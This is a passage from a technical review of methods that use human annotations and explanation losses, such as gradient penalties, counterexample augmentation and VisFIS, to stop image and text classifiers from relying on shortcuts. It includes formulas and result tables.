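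Averaging over all the images removes this noise, but not the ripple's share of the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1000a)^2 = 1 + 50.$$

The ripple accounts for 50 of the penalty's 51 units. Suppose training minimises only this penalty by plain gradient descent, with a step size of one millionth. One step removes the ripple but only reduces $w$ from 1 to 0.999998. The explanation loss has dropped by 98%, yet the model uses the shortcut almost as much as before. Halving $w$ would take about 350,000 steps, and a step size above two millionths would make the ripple grow. Optimisers that scale the step separately for each weight would reduce the difference in how fast the ripple and $w$ shrink, and in real networks the ripple isn't confined to a separate weight. Still, a large fall in a gradient penalty may only mean that the network has become smoother.

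### Small changes to real images

The gradients of trained networks vary in a similar way. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly shifted each pixel value up or down by 8. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. Changes chosen to disturb the explanation had larger effects, and they affected integrated gradients least.

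Influence functions were less sensitive to random noise, which lowered the rank correlation between the old and new rankings of training images to about 0.8. But after deliberately chosen changes, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

Curvature explains the sensitivity of gradients. For a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

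where $S$ is the class score and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. A linear model has $H=0$, so its gradient never changes. In the ripple example the second derivative reaches 10,000, and a shift of 0.001 can change the gradient by more than 8. Images make this worse because small changes to many thousands of pixels add up. The smaller CIFAR-10 images were indeed more stable than the ImageNet photographs.

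Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the heatmaps correctly show the network's sensitivity at both inputs, so the fragility is in the network. That distinction doesn't help an annotator, who may mark different regions depending on which of two nearly identical images they see.

These networks had learned from labels alone, so the experiment gives a reason for concern but doesn't show that correcting explanations fails. The gradient penalty worked well on DecoyMNIST, where the masks cover a square in thousands of images and errors in single updates can probably average out. Errors average out much less when a person corrects only a few dozen explanations.

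### Heatmaps that survive random weights

Explanations can also be too stable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks exceeded 95% training accuracy, which they could reach only by memorising the images. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

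Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one image remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values.

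If a map ignores the upper layers, an explanation loss on it would give those layers almost no training signal, so it could do little to correct a shortcut there. Losses that square the attributions may cause a related problem for integrated gradients, because squaring discards the signs, which were the part of the map that changed with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues did not train with an explanation loss, so both points are inferences from their results.

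*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. With a single object, a map of the object's edges looks like a good explanation whatever the network has learned. Images with a shortcut beside the real evidence are closer to the two-object case, so the 2018 result alone is not enough reason to reject a method for human-guided training.

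### Limits on what attributions reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone can tell from an attribution how a model responds to changes near a given input. Its theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

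For any test based on such an attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed probability that a test detects a dependence when one exists, and specificity is the guaranteed probability that it finds none when none exists. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and no test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness forces the feature's attribution to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. If the output rises from the baseline and levels off well before $x$, the attribution is large even though small changes near $x$ don't affect the output. If the output dips and then returns to its baseline value at $x$, where it is still rising steeply, the attribution is zero even though small changes there affect it a lot. The proof extends this to any pair of local behaviours, as long as the model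 can be flexible enough away from $x$.

The theorem applies only when some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, so it does not rule out using integrated gradients to find out what happens when a tag goes from absent (the baseline) to present. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, but in the ripple example that means changes well below 0.003.

The researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions identified the features that mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, while most shortcuts cover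 many pixels.

Evaluating the model repeatedly gives a guarantee, at a price. For one feature, $n$ random evaluations never raise a false alarm and detect a dependence with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the feature change, $\varepsilon$ the smallest output change of interest and $L$ the steepest possible slope. With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, five evaluations give 92%. For ten features changed together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000.

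None of this involved an explanation loss. Training on one could make the problem worse, because it searches for weights that combine a low attribution with a good fit to the labels. By the theorem, models with such weights can still depend on the marked feature.

Shortcuts create a further difficulty because they are strongly correlated with the real evidence. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof assumes only that equally good models rank the features differently. If a model is retrained after every correction, the shortcut could drop in the ranking only because the new training run happened to favour another feature, then rise again in the next round. Averaging over several trained models would make the ranking more stable, but the average may not describe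 the model that people will use.

### Training on heatmaps from clean images

Blur and bad lighting distort explanations more than random noise does, and researchers have tried using an explanation loss to address these distortions. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) shows a photograph of a man with a fish. Grad-CAM highlights the fish in the clear image, but when the image is blurred, the map for the label "fish" moves to the man or the background.

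Ordinary further training on blurred images improved the predictions but left the maps distorted. The researchers therefore trained one network on clear images and used its Grad-CAM maps as targets for a second network that received the blurred copies. The second network's loss was

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \omega\,\big\|M_{\text{clear}} - M_{\text{blurred}}\big\|^2,$$

where $M_{\text{clear}}$ and $M_{\text{blurred}}$ are the two networks' maps and $\omega$ is the penalty weight. On images from wearable cameras, this raised the correlation with the clear-image maps by up to 229%, compared with less than 44% for ordinary further training. Predictions improved as well. In a study with 32 people, who rated maps out of ten, the maps from clear images averaged 7.8, the corrected maps 6.0 to 7.2 and the distorted maps 3.1 to 5.0, depending on the blur.

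Zhang and colleagues call this correlation "faithfulness", but it compares the maps of two networks. If a network uses the man to recognise the fish in a blurred photograph, the distorted map is the faithful one. The better predictions suggest that training changed more than the maps, but showing that the maps' content was responsible would require a control with random target maps. The method also assumes that the clear-image maps are right. If the first network relied on a hospital tag, the loss would train the second to rely on the tag in blurred images too.

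### Smoother networks

Curvature makes explanations fragile, so the obvious remedy is to reduce it. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bounds how much the gradient of a piecewise linear network can change between two inputs. The bound grows with the size of the weights and the number of facet edges crossed between the inputs, so weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, makes explanations more stable. Other methods penalise the second derivatives directly or replace the sharp edges with curves.

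Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, wanted a guarantee for every input near a training example. They were partly responding to the fact that people can deliberately separate a model's explanations from its behaviour. Their method passes ranges of values through the network, forwards to bound the output and backwards to bound the gradient. The loss penalises the width of the resulting range:

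$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\sum_i (u_i - l_i),$$

where $u_i$ and $l_i$ are upper and lower bounds on the gradient for input value $i$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. The bounds hold for every input in a small box around the example, though they can be wider than necessary. Computing them costs about as much as four forward passes.

In the ripple example, a box reaching 0.01 to either side covers more than a full wave, so the true width is 20 wherever the box is centred. The penalty therefore doesn't vanish at any shade, as the plain gradient penalty can. But the width is zero for $f(s)=s$, which relies fully on the shortcut. The constraint makes the gradient trustworthy over the box without making it small. Ghitu and colleagues' penalty on the steepest slope of the marked features adds the requirement that the gradient be small.

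On MNIST, test accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the box's radius, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random shifts of 8 shades correspond to a radius of 0.031, so protecting against noise of that size would lower accuracy by about 6%. With a radius of 0.01, accuracy fell by 5% on images of skin conditions and 3% on chest X-rays. In the extreme case, the network becomes a linear classifier.

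Stable explanations may also make a model's faults easier to find. Wicker and colleagues altered the labels in two financial datasets to favour one group, then measured how much of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. Their networks revealed the bias much more readily than ordinary ones did. This is the most relevant result for human-guided training, although they did not use the explanations to correct the models.

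Saliency-guided training is a cheaper idea. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, replace the input values with the smallest gradients by random ones and train the network to give the same answer:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

$\tilde X$ is the altered input, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities. After this training, deleting the words with the largest gradients from film reviews lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. On a fact-checking dataset, the drop rose only from 0.007 to 0.008. On CIFAR-10 images, the method doubled memory use and raised total training time from about 47 minutes to 155.

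Saliency-guided training uses no human annotations, so it relies on the network's own gradients to determine which parts of the input are irrelevant. On DecoyMNIST, a network that had started to use the gray square would keep using it and learn to do without parts of the digit. The training can therefore make the explanation cleaner while strengthening the network's reliance on the shortcut.

### Learning the mask together with the prediction

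Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, also dispense with annotators, but train a second network to draw the masks. Their method, ALIGN, alternates between the two networks. The mask network looks for a region $M(x)$ that makes

$$f_y\big(x\odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x\odot(1-M(x))\big)$$

as close to 1 as possible, where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The region should thus be enough for the right answer, and the rest of the image should not be. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains on the labels and on a loss that compares its Grad-CAM map with the mask. It trains without masks at first, because early ones would be unreliable.

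The experiments suggest that poor masks can lower accuracy compared with using no masks. The researchers tried replacing the learned masks with masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. Accuracy on all four photograph collections was lower than when they switched off the comparison with a mask, and on one collection it was 77.7% instead of 80.3%. Both versions kept a further term that encourages sparse and consistent heatmaps. Compared with ordinary training on the labels, accuracy with the SAM masks was lower on two collections and very slightly higher on the other two. The learned masks raised accuracy by up to 1.3 points on three collections and lowered it slightly on the fourth, compared with the version without masks.

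Hong and colleagues also trained on each collection and tested on the other three. ALIGN had the best accuracy of five methods in eight of the twelve combinations and did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its accuracy averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training and 63.4% for saliency-guided training. Individual results ranged from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6. This variation is unsurprising because the mask network learns what helps the classifier, and if a shortcut is enough to give the right answer, the best mask will pick out the shortcut.

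### Measuring whole regions

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, keep the human annotations and replace the gradient. They divide an image into 50 regions, run the model on combinations of them, and build up the smallest set that supports the prediction. Because this compares outputs for large changes, a ripple of 0.01 would hardly affect it. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_i F(v_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\phi(v_i, H_i) < \tau\big],$$

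where $v_i$ is the most influential region of image $i$, $F$ scores how well it supports the prediction, and $\phi$ is its overlap with the human mask $H_i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ switches the penalty on only if the overlap is below the threshold $\tau$. A smaller term discourages further regions outside the mask. Training applies both every tenth step, and only to images that the model classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75.

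The table shows the percent accuracy of three pretrained image models on Saliency-Bench, a set of photographs with object masks. The last column shows CLIP's training time per pass through the data. For CLIP and ViT, a similar method designed for their architecture replaces Grad-CAM.

| Training | CLIP | ViT | ResNet-101 | Time, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.8 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 43 s |
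| Input-gradient penalty | 60.3 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 1 min 47 s |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 64.0 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 1 min 21 s |
| Subset-based penalty | 65.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 7 min 50 s |

The subset-based penalty was the most accurate on all three models, but on CLIP it took about eleven times as long as ordinary training. Its heatmaps also highlighted the right object more often. The heatmap comparison favours the new method, because Chen and colleagues scored every model with the attribution method that only theirs had optimised. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they come from ordinary test images, not a shifted test set. With random noise added to the images, the method's advantage over label-only training shrank from 4.8 to 1.6 points for CLIP and grew from 0.9 to 4.1 points for ResNet-101.

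The researchers also trained an agent that operates a phone by tapping on screenshots, using the outline of the correct button as the annotation. The share of successful taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, in which case the gain would be three taps.

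## Using human annotations to change the training inputs

A human annotation can also correct a model without any explanation in the update step. The model is trained to predict the original label after the marked part of the input is altered. The annotator may still use an explanation to decide what to mark, so a misleading heatmap can hide a shortcut the model relies on. But once the right part is marked, a bad explanation can't affect the update.

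The invented X-ray model outputs 1 when an image has a hospital tag and 0 when it doesn't. Its gradient is zero in both cases, so a gradient penalty has nothing to correct. But if we erase the tag from an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and keep the label, the model outputs 0 for the edited copy when the correct output is 1. The ordinary prediction loss on that copy is large, and it stays large until the model uses something other than the tag.

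### Altered copies

CAIPI, the algorithm that adds altered copies of an image to the training set, works this way. If the mask $m$ is 1 where the person marked the image $x$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, each copy is

$$\bar x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot r, \qquad \bar y = y,$$

where $r$ holds the replacement values. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, call these copies counterexamples. They list three sources for $r$: random values, a chosen alternative value, or the same part of another training image from the same class. The third can fail completely. On DecoyMNIST every 3 has a square of the same shade, so a square from another 3 changes at most its position.

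In a linear classifier, the copies can force the weight of the marked feature to zero. Training enforces a minimum distance, the margin, between examples and the class boundary. If two copies differ only in the marked feature and both lie exactly on the margin, they have the same score. The feature's weight times the difference between the copies must then be zero, and since the copies do differ, the weight is zero. Teso and Kersting found that the effect of the copies depends on the classifier. On the 5×5 colour images where two rules fit the labels equally well, the copies clearly steered a linear classifier towards the intended rule when it favoured a few features, but had little effect when it tended to spread its weights over many.

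With one altered copy per image, the original square remains in half of the training images, and with three copies, in a quarter, so the square still carries information. If each pixel gets its own random value, a flexible network could learn to ignore squares that look like static and keep using the uniform ones. Results from Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this is not a serious problem on simple images. In their comparison, networks trained with altered copies reached 98.9% accuracy on the shifted test for digits and 87.7% for clothing, close to the 98.8% and 89.1% of networks trained without squares.

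LIME still highlighted about a third of the square after a gradient penalty had restored accuracy. Training on altered copies also restored accuracy, and it reduced the share of the square that LIME highlighted from 59.8% to 36.9%. Since two very different corrections left similar LIME scores, much of the remaining highlight is probably noise.

### Keeping the object and changing the background

An annotation of the relevant region allows two kinds of altered image. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used both. With $r=1$ on the object, $r=0$ elsewhere and filler values $\hat x$, the images are

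$$x_{\text{keep}} = r\odot x + (1-r)\odot\hat x, \qquad x_{\text{remove}} = (1-r)\odot x + r\odot\hat x.$$

The first keeps the object and its label. The second keeps the background, and training lowers the probability of the original label:

$$L = -\log p(y\,|\,x) - \log p(y\,|\,x_{\text{keep}}) - \log\big(1-p(y\,|\,x_{\text{remove}})\big).$$

They tested this on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. In the test images, the object was pasted onto a background from the next class in the list. The table's last column gives the average rise in the probability the model assigns to that next class when its background appears, so a lower figure means less reliance on backgrounds. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

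| Training | Ordinary test | Swapped background | Rise for the background's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.0 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5 | 48.5 | 9.9 |
| Object removed | 80.5 | 50.0 | 7.4 |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 9.2 |
| All three | 81.9 | 55.5 | 6.8 |

Both changes to the inputs did better than the gradient penalty on swapped backgrounds. Removing the object reduced reliance on backgrounds more than shuffling the background, which reduced it only slightly. Shuffling raised accuracy more, though much of its benefit probably came from extra training in recognising the objects, as Chang and colleagues suggest.

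With a much stronger gradient penalty, the heatmaps picked out the objects about as well as they did with shuffling, scoring 61.2 compared with 61.6. But accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds was 45.9% with that penalty and 53.3% with shuffling.

Newer methods replace the shuffled pixels with realistic scenes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a detector to find and cut out the object in each image, fills the hole left in the background, and pastes objects onto other backgrounds. It picks a type of background at random, then an image of that type, so the background no longer predicts the label. The classifier doesn't need the detector after training.

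### Training on the worst change

Random changes may miss the one that matters. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo and colleagues therefore train on the most damaging change to the marked region:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big) + \alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $m_n$ marks the irrelevant features of image $n$, $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any one feature, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. The limit $\kappa$ has to be large enough to turn one value of the shortcut into another. Otherwise a network could keep the second term small while still using the shortcut, because its output could stay constant near each value and jump in between.

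Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so they compare three approximations:

- Avg-Ex averages the loss over random changes.
- PGD-Ex searches for a damaging change by repeatedly moving the marked features in the direction that raises the loss. It may miss the worst one.
- IBP-Ex passes the whole range of permitted values through the network. It then trains on the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others. This covers every permitted change, but the ranges become too wide in networks of more than a few layers.

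Their earlier theorem showed that a gradient penalty removes a shortcut everywhere only if the model is very smooth. A companion theorem, again for Gaussian processes, limits how far the output can move when the shortcut changes by $\delta$:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha/\beta$ describes how quickly the functions vary, as before, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in the shortcut, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The new quantity, $C$, is the largest distance from any possible input to its nearest low-loss input along the shortcut direction. If training makes the loss low everywhere, $C$ is zero and the model can ignore the shortcut without being smooth. The theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve this. The difficulty is now finding the damaging changes rather than smoothing the model.

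That search becomes harder as the marked region grows. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant features, each equal to the target, and one relevant feature that equals the target plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature, their combined weight is

$$\frac{D}{D+K}.$$

With $K=10$, this is 9% for one irrelevant pixel, 62% for the 16 pixels of a DecoyMNIST square and 99% for a region of 784 pixels. The noise differs from pixel to pixel, so the model can average it away and recover the shortcut. Adding the same random shift to every marked pixel would prevent this, because the pixels would then amount to one noisy reading, with a combined weight of 9% however many there were.

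The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group of test images, averaged over three runs. The digits dataset is a harder version of DecoyMNIST in which the shortcut fills half of the image. The leaf dataset shows leaves from healthy and diseased sugar beet plants, photographed on a nutrient gel that ordinary networks use as a shortcut. For skin lesions, the masks mark the coloured patches that occur next to benign lesions.

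| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Random changes did little on the digits, as the linear example predicts. PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, though IBP-Ex's margin on digits was small. Combining either method with the penalty worked far better on digits than using the method or the penalty alone. The benefit was smaller on the other datasets, and on leaves PGD-Ex did slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

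The gradients explain the result on digits. The gradient penalty alone flattened the network's response to both halves of the image. The typical gradient in the shortcut half was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient in the digit half. With IBP-Ex, the gradient in the shortcut half was 6.7, but only 5% of the gradient in the digit half. The penalty reduced the absolute response to the shortcut, and the altered inputs kept the network responsive to the digit.

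The results for skin lesions are less encouraging when split by diagnosis. PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. Some of this fall is expected because no cancer has a patch. A network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer will catch more cancers for the wrong reason, and removing that shortcut shows how weak its diagnosis was otherwise. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy on cancers even more, to 63.2%.

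### VisFIS on questions about images

Changed inputs and explanation losses can also work together. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combine them for visual question answering, where earlier explanation losses had gained as much from random annotations as from human ones. Their networks do not process raw pixels. A separate detector first finds objects, and each object's box becomes a list of numbers. Let $x_e$ be the input with only the important boxes intact, $x_u$ the input with only the unimportant ones, $e$ the human importance scores and $\tilde e$ the model's explanation. VisFIS adds four terms to the prediction loss:

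$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{suff}} &= -\log f_\theta(x_e)_y\\
L_{\text{unc}} &= D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Uniform}\,\|\,f_\theta(x_u)\big)\\
L_{\text{inv}} &= \|\tilde e_u\|_1\\
L_{\text{align}} &= 1-\cos(e,\tilde e)
\end{aligned}
$$

Sufficiency requires the right answer from the important boxes alone. Uncertainty requires the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers when those boxes are missing. Both change the inputs. Invariance penalises importance scores on the unimportant boxes, and alignment rewards explanations that match the human scores, so these two are explanation losses. An alternative invariance term changes the inputs instead. It adds random unimportant boxes to the important ones and penalises any change in the answer probabilities:

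$$L_{\text{inv-data}} = \mathbb{E}_u\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_e)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_{e\cup u})\big).$$

The experiments used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks for every question. GQA has real photographs, with the relevant objects taken from the program that generated each question. VQA-HAT has photographs that people unblurred with a mouse, which recorded where they looked. For the shifted tests, the researchers grouped questions by their opening words and put 80% of each group on one side of the split, so that the mix of questions differed between training and testing. The table gives accuracy on these tests in percent.

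| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random boxes removed | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS scored 4.7 points higher than the strongest method without annotations, which removed boxes at random. With random annotations, VisFIS fell below ordinary training on all three datasets, so the gain depended on what people had marked. The gain was smaller for LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, whose shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

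Ying and colleagues also tested the terms separately on CLEVR-XAI. Plausibility in this table is the rank correlation between model and human importance scores, multiplied by 100.

| Added term | Change in shifted accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8 |
| Invariance, changed inputs | −0.9 | 14.3 |
| Uncertainty | +1.5 | 8.6 |
| Invariance, explanation loss | +2.1 | 28.6 |
| Random boxes removed | +2.3 | 17.3 |
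| Sufficiency | +4.1 | 16.3 |
| Alignment | +4.8 | 37.2 |
| All four VisFIS terms | +7.0 | 22.7 |

The largest single gain came from an explanation loss, so this study does not show that changing inputs is always better. Removing boxes at random, which needs no annotation, adds 2.3 points, more than half of the gain from sufficiency. The researchers also randomised the annotations for one term at a time in the full method. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random annotations for sufficiency and to 39.6% with random annotations for alignment. It was 44.2% with random annotations for invariance, so that term may help mainly as regularisation.

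The plausibility scores are harder to reconcile with the usual account of why such training works. The full method gave the best accuracy, but its explanations agreed with people less than the uncorrected network's did. Across all the models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

### Plausible explanations that are also faithful

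Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility is informative only if the explanation is faithful. To estimate faithfulness, they checked whether the model stayed confident when they kept only the boxes that an explanation ranked highest, and whether its confidence fell when they removed those boxes. They then grouped about four million test predictions by these scores and fitted a curve of accuracy against plausibility in each group.

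In the group with the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This makes sense because an unfaithful explanation can point to the right object even if the model didn't use that object.

The curves are correlations, as Ying and colleagues point out, so they do not prove that making faithful explanations more plausible would make the answers better. The pattern also depends on where the shortcut is. In visual question answering, the main shortcut is in the question, so a model that answers a question about a cat from the box around a chair will usually be wrong. On the DecoyMNIST training images, a model that relies on the square would nearly always be right, even though a faithful explanation would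 highlight the square and so be implausible.

### Three shortcuts and four measures

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the VisFIS objectives on images where the shortcut is visible. In their experiment with clothing pasted onto photographs, the two explanation losses raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average but changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The experiment, which included patches, backgrounds and colour casts, also tested sufficiency and uncertainty. Each dataset had 20,000 training images. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a pretrained vision transformer that processes an image as a set of patches.

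The sufficiency term raised accuracy most on the shifted test, the first of their four measures, by up to 4.8 points on average. This term trained the network on the item alone, against a background of the average colour. The gains were clearest for patches and for backgrounds that nearly always matched the class. They were weaker for colour casts, and there was little to gain where the shortcut was weak. The uncertainty term rarely helped. Chang and colleagues had also found that pushing the model towards a uniform answer worked poorly, and had lowered the probability of the original class instead.

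Accuracy on ordinary test images often fell as accuracy on shifted images rose. The shortcut still predicts the label in ordinary images, so this drop is not in itself a failure.

The second measure was reliance. Dembinsky and colleagues gave the networks images that contained only the item or only the shortcut and calculated

$$\Phi = A_{\text{item}} - A_{\text{shortcut}},$$

the difference between the two accuracies. A positive value means that the network does better with the item. Uncorrected networks relied mainly on the patch even when it matched the class only half of the time, but on the background or colour only when the match was strong. Sufficiency moved the networks towards the item most reliably.

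This measure favours sufficiency, however, because sufficiency trains on the same kind of item-only images used in the test, so some of the rise in $A_{\text{item}}$ may come from familiarity. Ying and colleagues used a similar score and found that such scores did not improve predictions of shifted accuracy. The shifted test in Dembinsky and colleagues' study does not favour sufficiency in this way, since it uses complete images.

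Plausibility, the third measure, rose only modestly with sufficiency. The fourth was faithfulness, which they tested by replacing parts of the image in order of importance:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(L_k - M_k), \qquad w_k = \Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

$M_k$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after $k$ of the $n$ steps of removing the most important parts first, and 0 otherwise. $L_k$ is defined the same way for removing the least important parts first. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early when the most important parts are removed first and late when the least important parts are. The weights $w_k$ make early steps count more.

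For ResNet18, sufficiency often lowered this faithfulness score. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, it improved shifted accuracy and reliance but lowered the faithfulness of all six explanation methods. A better model can be harder to explain because, if a network depends on one small patch, a heatmap can score well just by highlighting that patch, whereas evidence spread over a shirt is harder to rank pixel by pixel. Sufficiency may also have affected the test itself, since it trains a network to handle regions of average colour and the test replaces removed pixels with the average colour. Predictions may therefore change more slowly as pixels are removed, whatever the heatmap shows. But a version of the test that added noise gave broadly similar results, so this is unlikely to be the whole reason for the lower scores.

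The transformer was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve. Its results on accuracy, reliance and plausibility followed the same pattern. Faithfulness improved more often than with ResNet18, but no objective was consistently best.

### Why alignment helped in one study and not the other

Alignment alone added 4.8 points in VisFIS and very little in the clothing experiment. One likely reason is that the annotations in VisFIS add more information to the labels. Two questions about the same scene can concern different objects, and the human scores identify the relevant object when an answer such as "red" does not. In the clothing images, the mask always marks the single item of clothing, and training on the label already pushes the network to learn that item's shape.

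The inputs also differ. CLEVR-XAI images have 15 boxes, and the explanation gives each box one score. The clothing networks had a separate gradient for every pixel, so there were far more ways to make the explanation look right without changing the prediction. The shortcut was also in the image and could still affect the output between the training points.

The choice of explanation method may matter just as much. The 4.8-point gain from alignment was measured with expected gradients, a sampled version of integrated gradients that follows the output over large changes to the input. Dembinsky and colleagues used plain input gradients because those had worked best in the full VisFIS method. For alignment alone, expected gradients had done better, with 71.8% accuracy on CLEVR-XAI validation images compared with 71.0% for input gradients. HINT, which aligns rankings using input gradients, gained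 only 1.2 points on the shifted test, which is about the margin of error. The gain from alignment may therefore have depended on a more faithful explanation.

Tuning is a less likely cause. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each weight by accuracy on shifted data, which should have favoured their losses, whereas Ying and colleagues used performance on ordinary validation data. But the clothing experiment tried no weight above 1, and its invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss. Larger weights might have changed the predictions more, although the explanations had already stopped improving. Ying and colleagues reported alignment with plain input gradients only on ordinary validation data, not on the shifted test, so we don't know how much each cause contributed.

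### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

Changing the inputs works only if the change removes the shortcut and keeps the evidence the model should use. If the shortcut is a colour cast, an image showing only the shirt still contains it. Recolouring every image at random would break the link between colour and class, but someone would have to identify colour as the shortcut, because a mask only marks a location.

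Text is difficult to alter because changing one feature may require changes elsewhere. A true counterfactual of a review is what the text would have been if that feature were different and everything else that shaped it were the same. Producing one requires knowing how the feature affects the rest of the text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a case with reviews where training on such altered examples does not produce a robust classifier.

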